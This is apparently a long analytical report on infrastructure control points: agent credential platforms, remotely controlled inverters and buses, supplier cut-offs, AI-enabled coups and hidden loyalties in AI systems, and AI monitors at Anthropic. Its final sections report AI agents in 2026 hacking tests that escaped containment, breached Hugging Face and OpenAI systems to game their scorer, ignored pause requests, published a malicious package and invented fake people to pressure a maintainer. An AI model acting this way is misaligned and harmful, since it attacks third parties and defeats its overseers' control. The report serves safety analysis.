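There is little good evidence on how well such measures resist a determined attacker. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and examined 22 of them that had published code or other materials. Few of these tested defences against attackers who adapt to them, and the studies measured success in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Most tested a single agent and paid less attention to attacks that unfold over a long period. Baek and colleagues caution that their findings describe only the studies they selected.

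### Keys held by the customer

Customers can also limit what a captured platform can do by controlling the master encryption key themselves. Composio normally encrypts each project's tokens with a separate key, but it controls the master key that unlocks those keys. It also lets a customer keep the master key in its own cloud account and run a proxy there, a small program that decrypts the tokens and sends the requests. An intruder who copied Composio's store would then get only encrypted tokens and would have to break into each customer's proxy to read them.

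However, Composio still runs the control plane, so someone who seized it might be able to send the proxies requests that looked genuine, much as an intruder might get a hardware security module to sign forgeries. The harm would depend on what each proxy checked before carrying out a request. A customer who suspected trouble could disable the master key and make all its stored tokens unreadable at once, but any token a thief had already copied in readable form would work until the service revoked it.

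The customer has to run the proxy, keep it updated and protect the key. If it loses the key, its agents stop working and its staff have to reconnect every account. A large bank might accept this work, but a ten-person firm would probably do it badly.

### Separate identities for agents

When an agent uses an employee's own login, it is hard to tell from the records which of them acted. If the agent has its own identity, investigators can see whether it or the employee sent a message, and the company can cut off the agent without locking the employee out. Composio's *Agent credentials at scale* recommends giving agents their own identities and limiting each agent to the accounts of the user it serves.

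If each agent has its own identity, a firm with 200 employees and three agents per employee has 600 more identities to create, review and delete. Letting agents share access is easier, and Composio also sells a single connection that all the agents on a team can use. Revoking a shared connection stops every agent that relies on it, so people are slower to revoke it when they only suspect a problem.

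Standards bodies have mostly extended existing login standards to cover agents, as NIST and CISA did in their token guidelines. Since 2020, OAuth has had a token exchange extension that lets a token identify both a user and the program acting for her. A service can then let the user delete a file but refuse the same request from her agent.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth and has rules meant to prevent the confused deputy problem. A connector must accept only tokens meant for it and must not pass them on to another service. Someone who captures a platform can still use the genuine identities of all the agents it runs, so these standards are better at showing which agent acted than who was controlling it.

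## Remote control of vehicles, inverters and other equipment

Permissions on an agent platform mostly give access to accounts and data. Many manufacturers have similar access to physical machines, because buses, tractors, solar equipment and robots now come with an internet connection. Someone who captured a manufacturer's server might be able to affect every machine that connects to it, but what they could make the machines do varies widely.

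### From the server to the machine

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current the grid carries. The inverter is usually also the part of a solar installation that connects to the internet. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the industry association SolarPower Europe, describes the usual arrangement on rooftops. The inverter sends its readings to the manufacturer's cloud service through the building's router or a SIM card. When someone logs in to the cloud service and changes a setting, the service sends the change back over the same link, and the inverter's controller, a small computer, carries it out.

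Several companies may use this route. An installer can change settings on the systems it fitted, and an aggregator, which runs many small plants as if they were one power station, can raise or lower their output. Both generally connect through the manufacturer's service, so the manufacturer decides what each may do. The manufacturer itself can usually reach every inverter of its brand. Operators of solar plants above one megawatt, however, normally end the manufacturer's direct access once the plant is working, although the manufacturer still supplies software updates.

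Buses use much the same chain, with a SIM card in each vehicle. Machines in remote places may use a satellite link, which adds another company with its own control plane.

### What remote access allows

Reading a machine's data is the most common kind of access and does the least direct harm, though a bus's location or a factory's power use may be valuable to a spy. Disabling a machine takes only one command that its controller accepts. Changing its software is potentially much more powerful, because new software could add a way to disable the machine or alter how it works. But software can move only the parts that the hardware lets it move, so an update can't let anyone steer a bus remotely if the bus has no motor that turns the wheels on a computer's instruction.

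Steering a vehicle in real time also requires a fast, reliable link and a view of the road. Some cars already accept limited movement commands, such as Teslas with a feature that lets owners call their car to them with a phone app. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) mentions that US regulators began investigating crashes involving this feature in January 2025. An inverter is much easier to control than a car because a captor only has to change a few numbers, such as how much power it produces.

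DNV made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that anyone with remote access to an inverter can do all of this, including changing its software. Many brands restrict what installers and other companies can do, but no rule required them to, and DNV's security assessments often found no such restrictions.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that they got in through a misconfigured remote-login device and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect, and large numbers dropped off the network within about 45 minutes.

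The attackers had captured a control plane whose commands the modems accepted, so they didn't need to forge an update. Viasat found no sign that they had tampered with the modems' software. The damage stayed within one section of the network, which served mainly homes, and Viasat's government customers on the same satellite kept their service. A factory reset could repair a modem, but Viasat often found it quicker to send a new one, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

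The German manufacturer Enercon used the same satellite service to monitor wind turbines. It lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 of them, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts (GW), according to Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The turbines kept producing power in automatic mode, according to an Enercon statement published by Evwind. SolarPower Europe reports instead that many wind farms without a backup link shut down. Enercon is the better source on its own turbines, but other companies' wind farms may have fared worse.

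The 11 GW stayed available because the turbines could regulate themselves without the link. If Enercon had designed them to stop when they lost the link, the attackers could have removed up to 11 GW from the grid without controlling any of them. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that Enercon had restored the link to just over 95% of the turbines by 19 April, 54 days after the attack.

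### Suppliers that disabled machines

In spring 2022, Russian troops reportedly took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Farm Equipment (2022) reports that the dealership, Agrotek, tracked the machines by GPS as far as Chechnya and disabled them remotely. The thieves moved the machines more than 700 miles but couldn't use any of them, according to a CNN story carried by CTV News. DW notes that the CNN story relied on an unnamed source in Melitopol.

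Here a supplier used remote access to protect its own property, and most people would probably approve. But the same lock would also stop a farmer's combine harvester in the middle of the harvest, so it protects farmers only as long as nobody else gains the supplier's access.

The other supplier case is disputed. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and showed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few" inverters had shown the message and that it hadn't controlled them remotely. According to Deye, the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised for use, and these had failed because distributors weren't allowed to sell them in the US. Sol-Ark, an American company whose inverters contain Deye's technology, said that the affected ones weren't its products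 and that it had no control over Deye's actions.

The extent of the shutdown is also uncertain. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024) lists three countries, but Deye said that only devices in the US were affected. If the inverters stopped as owners reported, the cause was a rule that Deye had already written into them, so nobody had to send a command on the day. Disconnecting such an inverter from the internet might not prevent a shutdown, but Deye's statement to heise online didn't say whether the check needs a server.

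### The test of Norwegian buses

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could send software updates directly to each of its buses and had access, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air.

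The test showed that Yutong had access, but Ruter doesn't describe anyone using it to stop a bus. Nobody could have driven the bus remotely either. According to Fortune, the Danish transport company Movia told the Associated Press that the findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is compatible with Ruter's conclusion if taking control means driving, since someone might still be able to switch off the bus's power supply remotely without being able to steer it.

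Yutong rejected the concern. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company called remote control "technically impossible" and said it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and only for comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Yutong may well use its access that way, but whether the limit would hold after a seizure depends on where approval is checked. If the check runs on Yutong's server, someone who captured the server could skip it, but they would also have to defeat equipment in the bus if that equipment refuses unapproved updates.

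Ruter also reports that experts found flaws in a Chinese platform that distributes updates for Yutong and other clients, and that the platform's owner fixed them. A city that bought buses from several manufacturers might still depend on one such platform without knowing it.

### Half a million inverters

A power grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use at every moment. When a power station suddenly fails, the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz), falls until other plants make up the loss. Grid operators in continental Europe have long kept enough fast reserve to cover a sudden imbalance of 3 GW, according to the *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* from ENTSO-E, their association. ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* (2025) records that the operators amended the rule for sizing this reserve in December 2025, so 3 GW is best treated as a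 historical benchmark.

Suppose someone seizes a manufacturer's cloud service and switches off half a million home inverters of 10 kilowatts (kW) each. At full output, the grid would lose

500,000 × 10 kW = 5,000,000 kW = 5 GW,

which is well above 3 GW. An event in 2023 gives a rough idea of the effect. Two French nuclear plants failed together and the grid lost 2.66 GW, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz. That is a drop of 0.12 Hz, or 0.045 Hz for each gigawatt. At the same rate, losing 5 GW would bring the frequency down to about 49.77 Hz. The fast reserves are meant to work down to 49.8 Hz, and below that operators turn to emergency plans, as ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) explains. The loss would thus take the grid slightly outside its normal limits, which is serious but far from a certain blackout. The true drop could be larger, since 5 GW would use up a reserve sized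 for 3.

However, half a million inverters would rarely produce 5 GW, because panels reach full output only in strong sunlight and produce nothing at night. Some inverters also have no internet connection. SolarPower Europe assumes that 70% of small installations are connected, though it thinks the real figure is above 90%. The table shows how much power the captor could remove under different conditions.

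| Output of the panels | 70% online | 90% online | All online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 GW | 4.5 GW | 5.0 GW |
| 75% | 2.6 GW | 3.4 GW | 3.8 GW |
| 50% | 1.8 GW | 2.3 GW | 2.5 GW |
| 25% | 0.9 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.3 GW |

With 70% of the inverters online, the loss exceeds 3 GW only when the panels are producing at least 86% of their maximum, which takes a very sunny day. Half a million inverters is therefore close to the smallest number that could cause a loss that large.

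The largest manufacturers have far more than that. DNV estimates that Huawei shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe between 2015 and 2023. About 65% of Europe's solar capacity is on roofs, where manufacturers usually keep their access. If the same is true of Huawei's inverters, and 70% of those are online, the company can reach

114 × 0.65 × 0.7 ≈ 52 GW.

Removing 3 GW would then require the panels to run at only about 6% of full output, which they exceed for most of a sunny day. The capacity used in this calculation is too high if some of the inverters were never installed or are in countries outside the continental grid, such as Britain, but it would have to be several times too high to change the conclusion. DNV counts seven manufacturers that can each reach more than 10 GW, though its rounded shipment figures give six. It estimates that a sudden loss of 10 GW would most likely set off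 a chain of further failures, but warns that this threshold needs more research.

The grid's response would depend on how quickly and where power was lost, as well as how much. If the inverters received the command at different times over an hour, other power stations could gradually replace them. If they all stopped in the same second, only the reserves would be fast enough. A loss spread across the continent would also affect local power lines and voltages less than the same loss in one region. DNV was most concerned that a captor could leave the inverters on and use them to make voltages swing rapidly, which might cause protective equipment to disconnect other generators. DNV couldn't determine how well existing controls would counteract such swings. The public version of its study omits the details of its simulations, so other researchers can't check them.

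None of this shows that a manufacturer intends to misuse its access. DNV found no direct evidence of a deliberate backdoor in a solar inverter, and considered a government-backed attack with a manufacturer's help very unlikely, partly because other countries might treat it as an act of war. It also thought that breaking into a manufacturer with good security would be difficult, though its calculation shows how much an attacker could gain by succeeding.

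### Local control, mixed fleets and machines offline

A person at the machine can often limit what someone who seizes control remotely can do. A bus driver, for example, can still steer and brake, but can't do much about a bus that won't start. Manual operation therefore keeps a machine from being disabled only if its essential parts work without the captured computer.

Operators can also cut the link. Ruter found that its Yutong buses had only one outside connection, and Bus-News' *Norway* reports that removing the SIM card breaks it at once. Ruter also planned to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached a bus. Experts told Ruter that this would get harder. The buses were about as advanced as a 2016 car, and later models will have more driver assistance, more automation and more closely connected systems.

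After attackers got into the office systems of two German wind companies, Nordex in March 2022 and Deutsche Windtechnik in April 2022, each company protected the turbines it serviced by immediately cutting its connections to the wind farms. The farms kept running because other companies operated them.

Buying from several manufacturers limits the number of machines that one of them can disable, but different brands may share a management service. Solarman, a cloud platform that manages solar equipment made by other companies, has access to roughly 200 GW of capacity, according to SolarPower Europe. That is nearly four times the estimate for Huawei's European rooftops, although much of Solarman's capacity may be outside Europe. Researchers at the security firm Bitdefender found flaws in Solarman's platform that would have let an attacker take over any account on it.

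A captor can't remotely control machines that are offline, but fewer machines are offline than owners' interests alone would suggest. Some manufacturers limit the warranty on an inverter that isn't connected. Owners who disconnect their machines also lose security updates and the readings they would use to detect faults.

On-site repair works well for one machine but is slow for many. If each of the half million inverters needed a visit, 5,000 technicians repairing eight a day each would need twelve and a half working days, assuming they could get clean software and had no other customers. Enercon's 54 days suggest that real repairs could take much longer, since it had to reconnect only 5,800 turbines, which had never stopped working.

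### Rules for connected equipment

Most vehicle rules concern how well a manufacturer protects its own access to vehicles. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to find and manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The European Union has applied it to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, for example with signing keys, and to keep track of which version each vehicle has. They must also tell owners about updates and ensure that a failed update leaves the vehicle safe. These duties should make attacks by outsiders harder, but they do little to stop a manufacturer from misusing its access, whether by choice or on a government's orders.

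The US connected vehicle rule, which the Commerce Department adopted in January 2025, instead restricts who may supply the technology. From model year 2027, it bars the sale of passenger vehicles whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies linked to China or Russia. A similar ban on communication hardware starts in model year 2030. The rule excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it wouldn't cover a city bus like the one Ruter tested. It also gives no protection if someone captures an American or European manufacturer's server.

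According to SolarPower Europe, a Lithuanian law forbids manufacturers from countries Lithuania considers high-risk, including China, to access the control systems of wind and solar plants above 100 kW. The law took effect for new plants in May 2025 and gave existing ones another year to comply. Owners may still buy these manufacturers' equipment, but another company has to handle remote maintenance and updates. If a few maintenance companies took over this work for many brands, they would become new points of seizure, though Lithuania could inspect them. The law also exempts small rooftop systems, which would include all the 10 kW inverters in the calculation.

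Other European rules also fit small installations badly because they place most security duties on the operators of important energy plants, while households operate their own rooftop panels. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require secure design for nearly all connected products from December 2027, but as of April 2025 it let inverter manufacturers assess their own compliance. DNV recommended stricter checks and a ban on controlling large numbers of devices from outside the EU, except from countries with equivalent security.

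In 2026, the United States extended its restrictions to foreign-made inverters and robots. FCC (2026), a notice from the US communications regulator, added them to a list of equipment that can't get the approval needed for sale unless it is exempt. Officials feared that foreign companies could turn off inverters, and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". The second fear resembles the 2018 warning about one server controlling many robots. The notice cites no case of anyone doing this, so it is evidence of official concern rather than of what a captor could achieve.

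The robot rule covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any docking station, have sensors and a network connection, and work at a distance from their operator. FCC's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives humanoid and four-legged robots as examples. According to Cooley (2026), a law firm's analysis, the rule also appears to include many robotic vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. It does not cover connected vehicles. In August the regulator narrowed the inverter rule to devices that can feed power into the grid, and exempted some devices made largely from US components by American or foreign-owned companies.

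Both parts of the rule depend mainly on where a machine is built, which is an imperfect guide to who can control it. An American company's robot needs an exemption if it is built abroad, even if the company runs all the servers in the United States. The rule also lets models approved before 28 July 2026 stay on sale, and the regulator will let their manufacturers send software updates until at least the start of 2029. Stopping the updates would have left known flaws unrepaired, but allowing them lets the manufacturers keep the access that worried the officials.

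## The people and authorities who can operate the controls

Every control point has people with permission to use it, because someone has to release updates, close accounts and repair faults. An attacker who can get one of these people to act doesn't have to break into anything, and one of them could also become the attacker.

### Acting through someone with permission

A dishonest insider already has access and mainly has to keep colleagues from noticing. Such an insider probably made the unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions in May 2025. Requiring several people to approve each change makes unauthorised changes harder.

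A deceived administrator thinks the request is legitimate. Lasse Collin, the maintainer of XZ Utils, let Jia Tan change its code after Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than a year. Requiring colleagues to approve a request doesn't help if the same deception fools all of them.

People who receive a legal order usually know what it will do, but they may be fined or imprisoned if they refuse. An order can also have wider effects than the government asked for. When the US banned foreign nationals from using two Claude models, Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone.

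Leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a secretly altered model, three engineers have to do the work, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all three agree is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the chief executive can replace anyone who refuses, he will have to ask 15 people on average to find three who agree. But about 12 will have refused, and one of them may well warn the board or the press. If AI agents that obey every order do the engineers' work, none of them will refuse, and there may be no one to warn the board or the press.

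### The argument about AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to whole countries. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers take power by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on his own power. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup.

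Both kinds need many helpers, who may refuse. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied. The country couldn't function well without those people's cooperation. Sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace them.

Forethought describes three risk factors, one of which is that AI workers in a government or army could be loyal to a single leader. This could start without a plot. A president who commands the armed forces has a lawful reason to want military robots to obey him, and their developers might never decide what the robots should do if his orders break the law.

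Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but secretly serves someone else. The authors think the heads of AI companies are the people most likely to arrange this. A chief executive could order the AI systems that build the company's next generation of models to give those models a hidden loyalty. Each generation could then pass it on until one of them runs military equipment.

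The remaining factor is exclusive access, which lets a few people use much better AI than anyone else has for hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy. It could also help them hide an AI system's loyalties from inspectors with weaker tools.

In one scenario, the single point of seizure is an AI adviser that most officers in an army consult because it is better than its competitors. Plotters hack it and have it tell every officer that their coup already has broad support in the military. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why such a lie could work. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most will join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters have traditionally captured radio stations to create that expectation. An AI adviser might be more useful, because it could give each officer a different reason to believe the coup will succeed.

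### What several suppliers would protect against

Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The suppliers' own tools must be independent too. If three companies design military robots using the same developer's AI, that developer might be able to plant the same hidden loyalty in all three companies' robots.

If three independent suppliers each provide a third of an army's robots, and each has a 5% chance of building a hidden loyalty into its robots, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. The chance that at least two do so, making most of the robots disloyal, is only 0.7%.

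Whether buying robots from three suppliers makes an army safer depends on what the loyal robots do in a crisis. Davidson said on AXRP that having 10% of the forces secretly loyal to the coup's leaders could be enough if the other 90% did nothing. In that case, splitting the army equally among three suppliers would nearly triple the risk, because any one supplier's third would be more than enough for a coup. Using several suppliers works much better if the loyal robots watch for disloyal ones and oppose them, or if human officers can quickly shut the disloyal ones off. Forethought recommends that systems from different developers monitor each other, and that autonomous weapons have a simple off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

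### Premises and objections

Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and also consider robots that can fully replace soldiers. They wrote in April 2025 that all three risk factors required AI much more advanced than existed then. Loyal AI workers and hidden loyalties would also require governments or armies to hand over important work to AI. At the time, they thought it would be very difficult to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent AI system unnoticed, because the training would take a lot of technical work and the resulting deception would be basic and easy to discover.

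Some of these conditions are closer to being met, since AI now does more of the work of building AI and developers give only a few partners access to some models. But neither change gives a leader an obedient army, so the argument is still mostly about future systems.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, asked how someone with a third of an army could defeat the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that this would fail if the larger group knew its members were all on the same side. The plotters need each soldier to be unsure what the others think. An army whose officers can talk to each other through a channel the plotters don't control is therefore better protected than one that relies on a single AI system for both advice and communication.

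Readers of the report raised other objections online. One feared outside hackers as much as leaders, because far more people could try to break into an AI company than could run one. Another suggested that a government worried about a coup might put its own allies in charge of AI companies, which could make a coup easier. A third objection was that measures against coups could do harm if they made an AI takeover more likely, since rule by misaligned AI might be worse than rule by a small group. A co-author replied that he didn't think such measures typically would, but that each needed separate examination.

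The authors acknowledge that a single national AI project might reduce reckless competition and better protect its models from foreign theft. They still recommend against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because its leaders would have no comparable rival to check them. They also accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose.

The argument about helpers is more convincing than the timetable for replacing them, and it applies to control points before it applies to armies. A military coup today needs many soldiers to cooperate, but closing a customer's cloud account probably takes only a few people.

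### When suppliers cut customers off

Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company backed by Russia's Rosneft, has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Microsoft cited the sanctions and that the suspension disrupted employees' email and Teams. Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for temporary communications.

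Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It accused Microsoft of acting only on its own interpretation of the sanctions, and complained that it had lost access to its own data and tools despite paying for its licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). On 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft. Two days later Nayara's lawyer told the judge that Microsoft had restored the services. Microsoft confirmed this and said it was talking to the EU about continuing them (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*, 2025). Nayara then dropped the case (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court didn't have to decide who was right.

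An EU measure led Microsoft, an American supplier, to cut off Nayara, an Indian company. Nayara could find another email service within days, but switching didn't restore its access to the data Microsoft held.

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit arose under the company's own rules, not a government's. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported allegations that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, assisted by a law firm, and said its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

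The services Microsoft disabled included specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith said the review had looked only at Microsoft's own business records and that Microsoft had never accessed the ministry's content, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) adds that the decision didn't affect Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel.

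The Israeli military gave no response on the record at the time. Unnamed military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit, known as Unit 8200, had expected the move and backed up its data, and that the cut-off did no damage, according to Lawfare. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that the unit had moved its data soon after the first article, reportedly to AWS. The unit had 50 days between that article and the cut-off. Nayara had already lost access by the time it sued, at most ten days after the sanctions.

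The third case concerns Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States sanctioned in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. Both accounts could be true if the court kept its service and only Khan lost his account. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether its own staff or the court's disabled the account, so this case is weaker evidence of a supplier's power than the other two.

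The complaints in all three cases are about losing a service, not about Microsoft altering anyone's data or software. The cases therefore show the power to stop a service, but provide little evidence of the power to change what it does. They also show some limits on that power when it is used openly, since Nayara knew whom to sue and Unit 8200 had time to leave. Someone who secretly gained the same permissions would be much harder to take to court.

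### AI agents with permission to act

AI agents now do some of the work inside AI companies. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI can do most of a task from general instructions while a human supervises. At the highest level, AI would choose the problem, solve it and deploy the solution without a human. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached that level.

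The 26% figure describes how Anthropic does its research, not who decides to release a model. An agent could lead every experiment behind a new model without having permission to release it to customers, and an agent with the right token could release a model even if it had led no research. The figure doesn't show which agents hold such tokens.

METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic uses AI in its research. Its November report found that human researchers remained in control, but that there were signs fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If so, a leader at Anthropic who wanted to build a secretly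 disloyal model would probably still need researchers who could refuse. McCandlish also acknowledged, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the report, which makes METR's conclusions harder to check.

Human supervision can also become a formality. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. If agents write ten times as much code and people spend the same total time reviewing it, they spend a tenth as long on each line. Reviewers might then approve a harmful change to the release system without understanding it, much as a deceived administrator would.

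Anthropic relies on other software to watch the agents. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions, but the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitor missed. A second system reviews what agents have already done. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 cases reach a human.

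This monitoring makes it harder for an agent to misuse its permissions unnoticed, but it also creates a new control point. Someone who could change the monitor's rules might be able to let a chosen agent's actions through, or block the work of all 30,000 agents at once. Who is allowed to edit those rules could therefore matter more than how much research Claude leads.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its employees. They might notice an improper release that employees had missed or were afraid to report. But being able to see a company's records doesn't give them the authority to stop a release, so they would still have to persuade someone who has it.

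## What AI systems have done against shared infrastructure

AI agents have broken into real companies that nobody had told them to attack, mostly while developers were testing the agents' hacking skills. The largest known intrusion of this kind was into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Someone who could secretly change the files there might alter many models at once.

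### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had fewer safeguards than the company's public products, and that the company had meant to keep them off the internet. They got online anyway and began searching other companies' systems for help, as many were stuck on tasks that may have been unsolvable. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

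Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the research groups METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The groups concluded that the agents could already produce the answers to their tasks and were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

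According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's timeline, they also had administrator-level access, or close to it, to several clusters (groups of servers that work together).

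OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, according to a summary by the blogger Dubach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, and verified that the software it releases was clean. The agents therefore probably didn't tamper with anything that Hugging Face's users downloaded. This doesn't show that they couldn't have, because they wanted information about a test, and altering a popular model wouldn't have helped them get it.

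Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' filters blocked requests that contained real attack data. The investigators ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A company that relied entirely on hosted models might have lost that time.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software. They obtained an internal service's signing key, used it to forge administrator credentials, and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

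Bales treated AI systems' ability to cooperate as an open question, and this intrusion partly answers it. Agents with separate tasks divided the work among themselves, and some put the group's aims ahead of their own assignments. But they got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. They cooperated well enough to break into a company, though a plan that needed precise timing might have failed.

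### Other intrusions into real systems

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during the company's cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

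The package is the clearest case so far of an AI system using a shared channel to run code on other people's machines. It reached few machines, and the model apparently published a package of its own instead of taking over one that many developers already used. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of test runs or say which safeguards Anthropic had removed, so the disclosure can't show how often a model would do this.

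The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models, in which agents had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations.

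Mythos 5 went outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), taking the other two. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code. The XZ Utils attacker probably also used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer, but over more than two years, whereas AISI's agents were active for only about three days. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first security alert.

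According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 was very hard to divert from this attack, even after the company told the model it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic said its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

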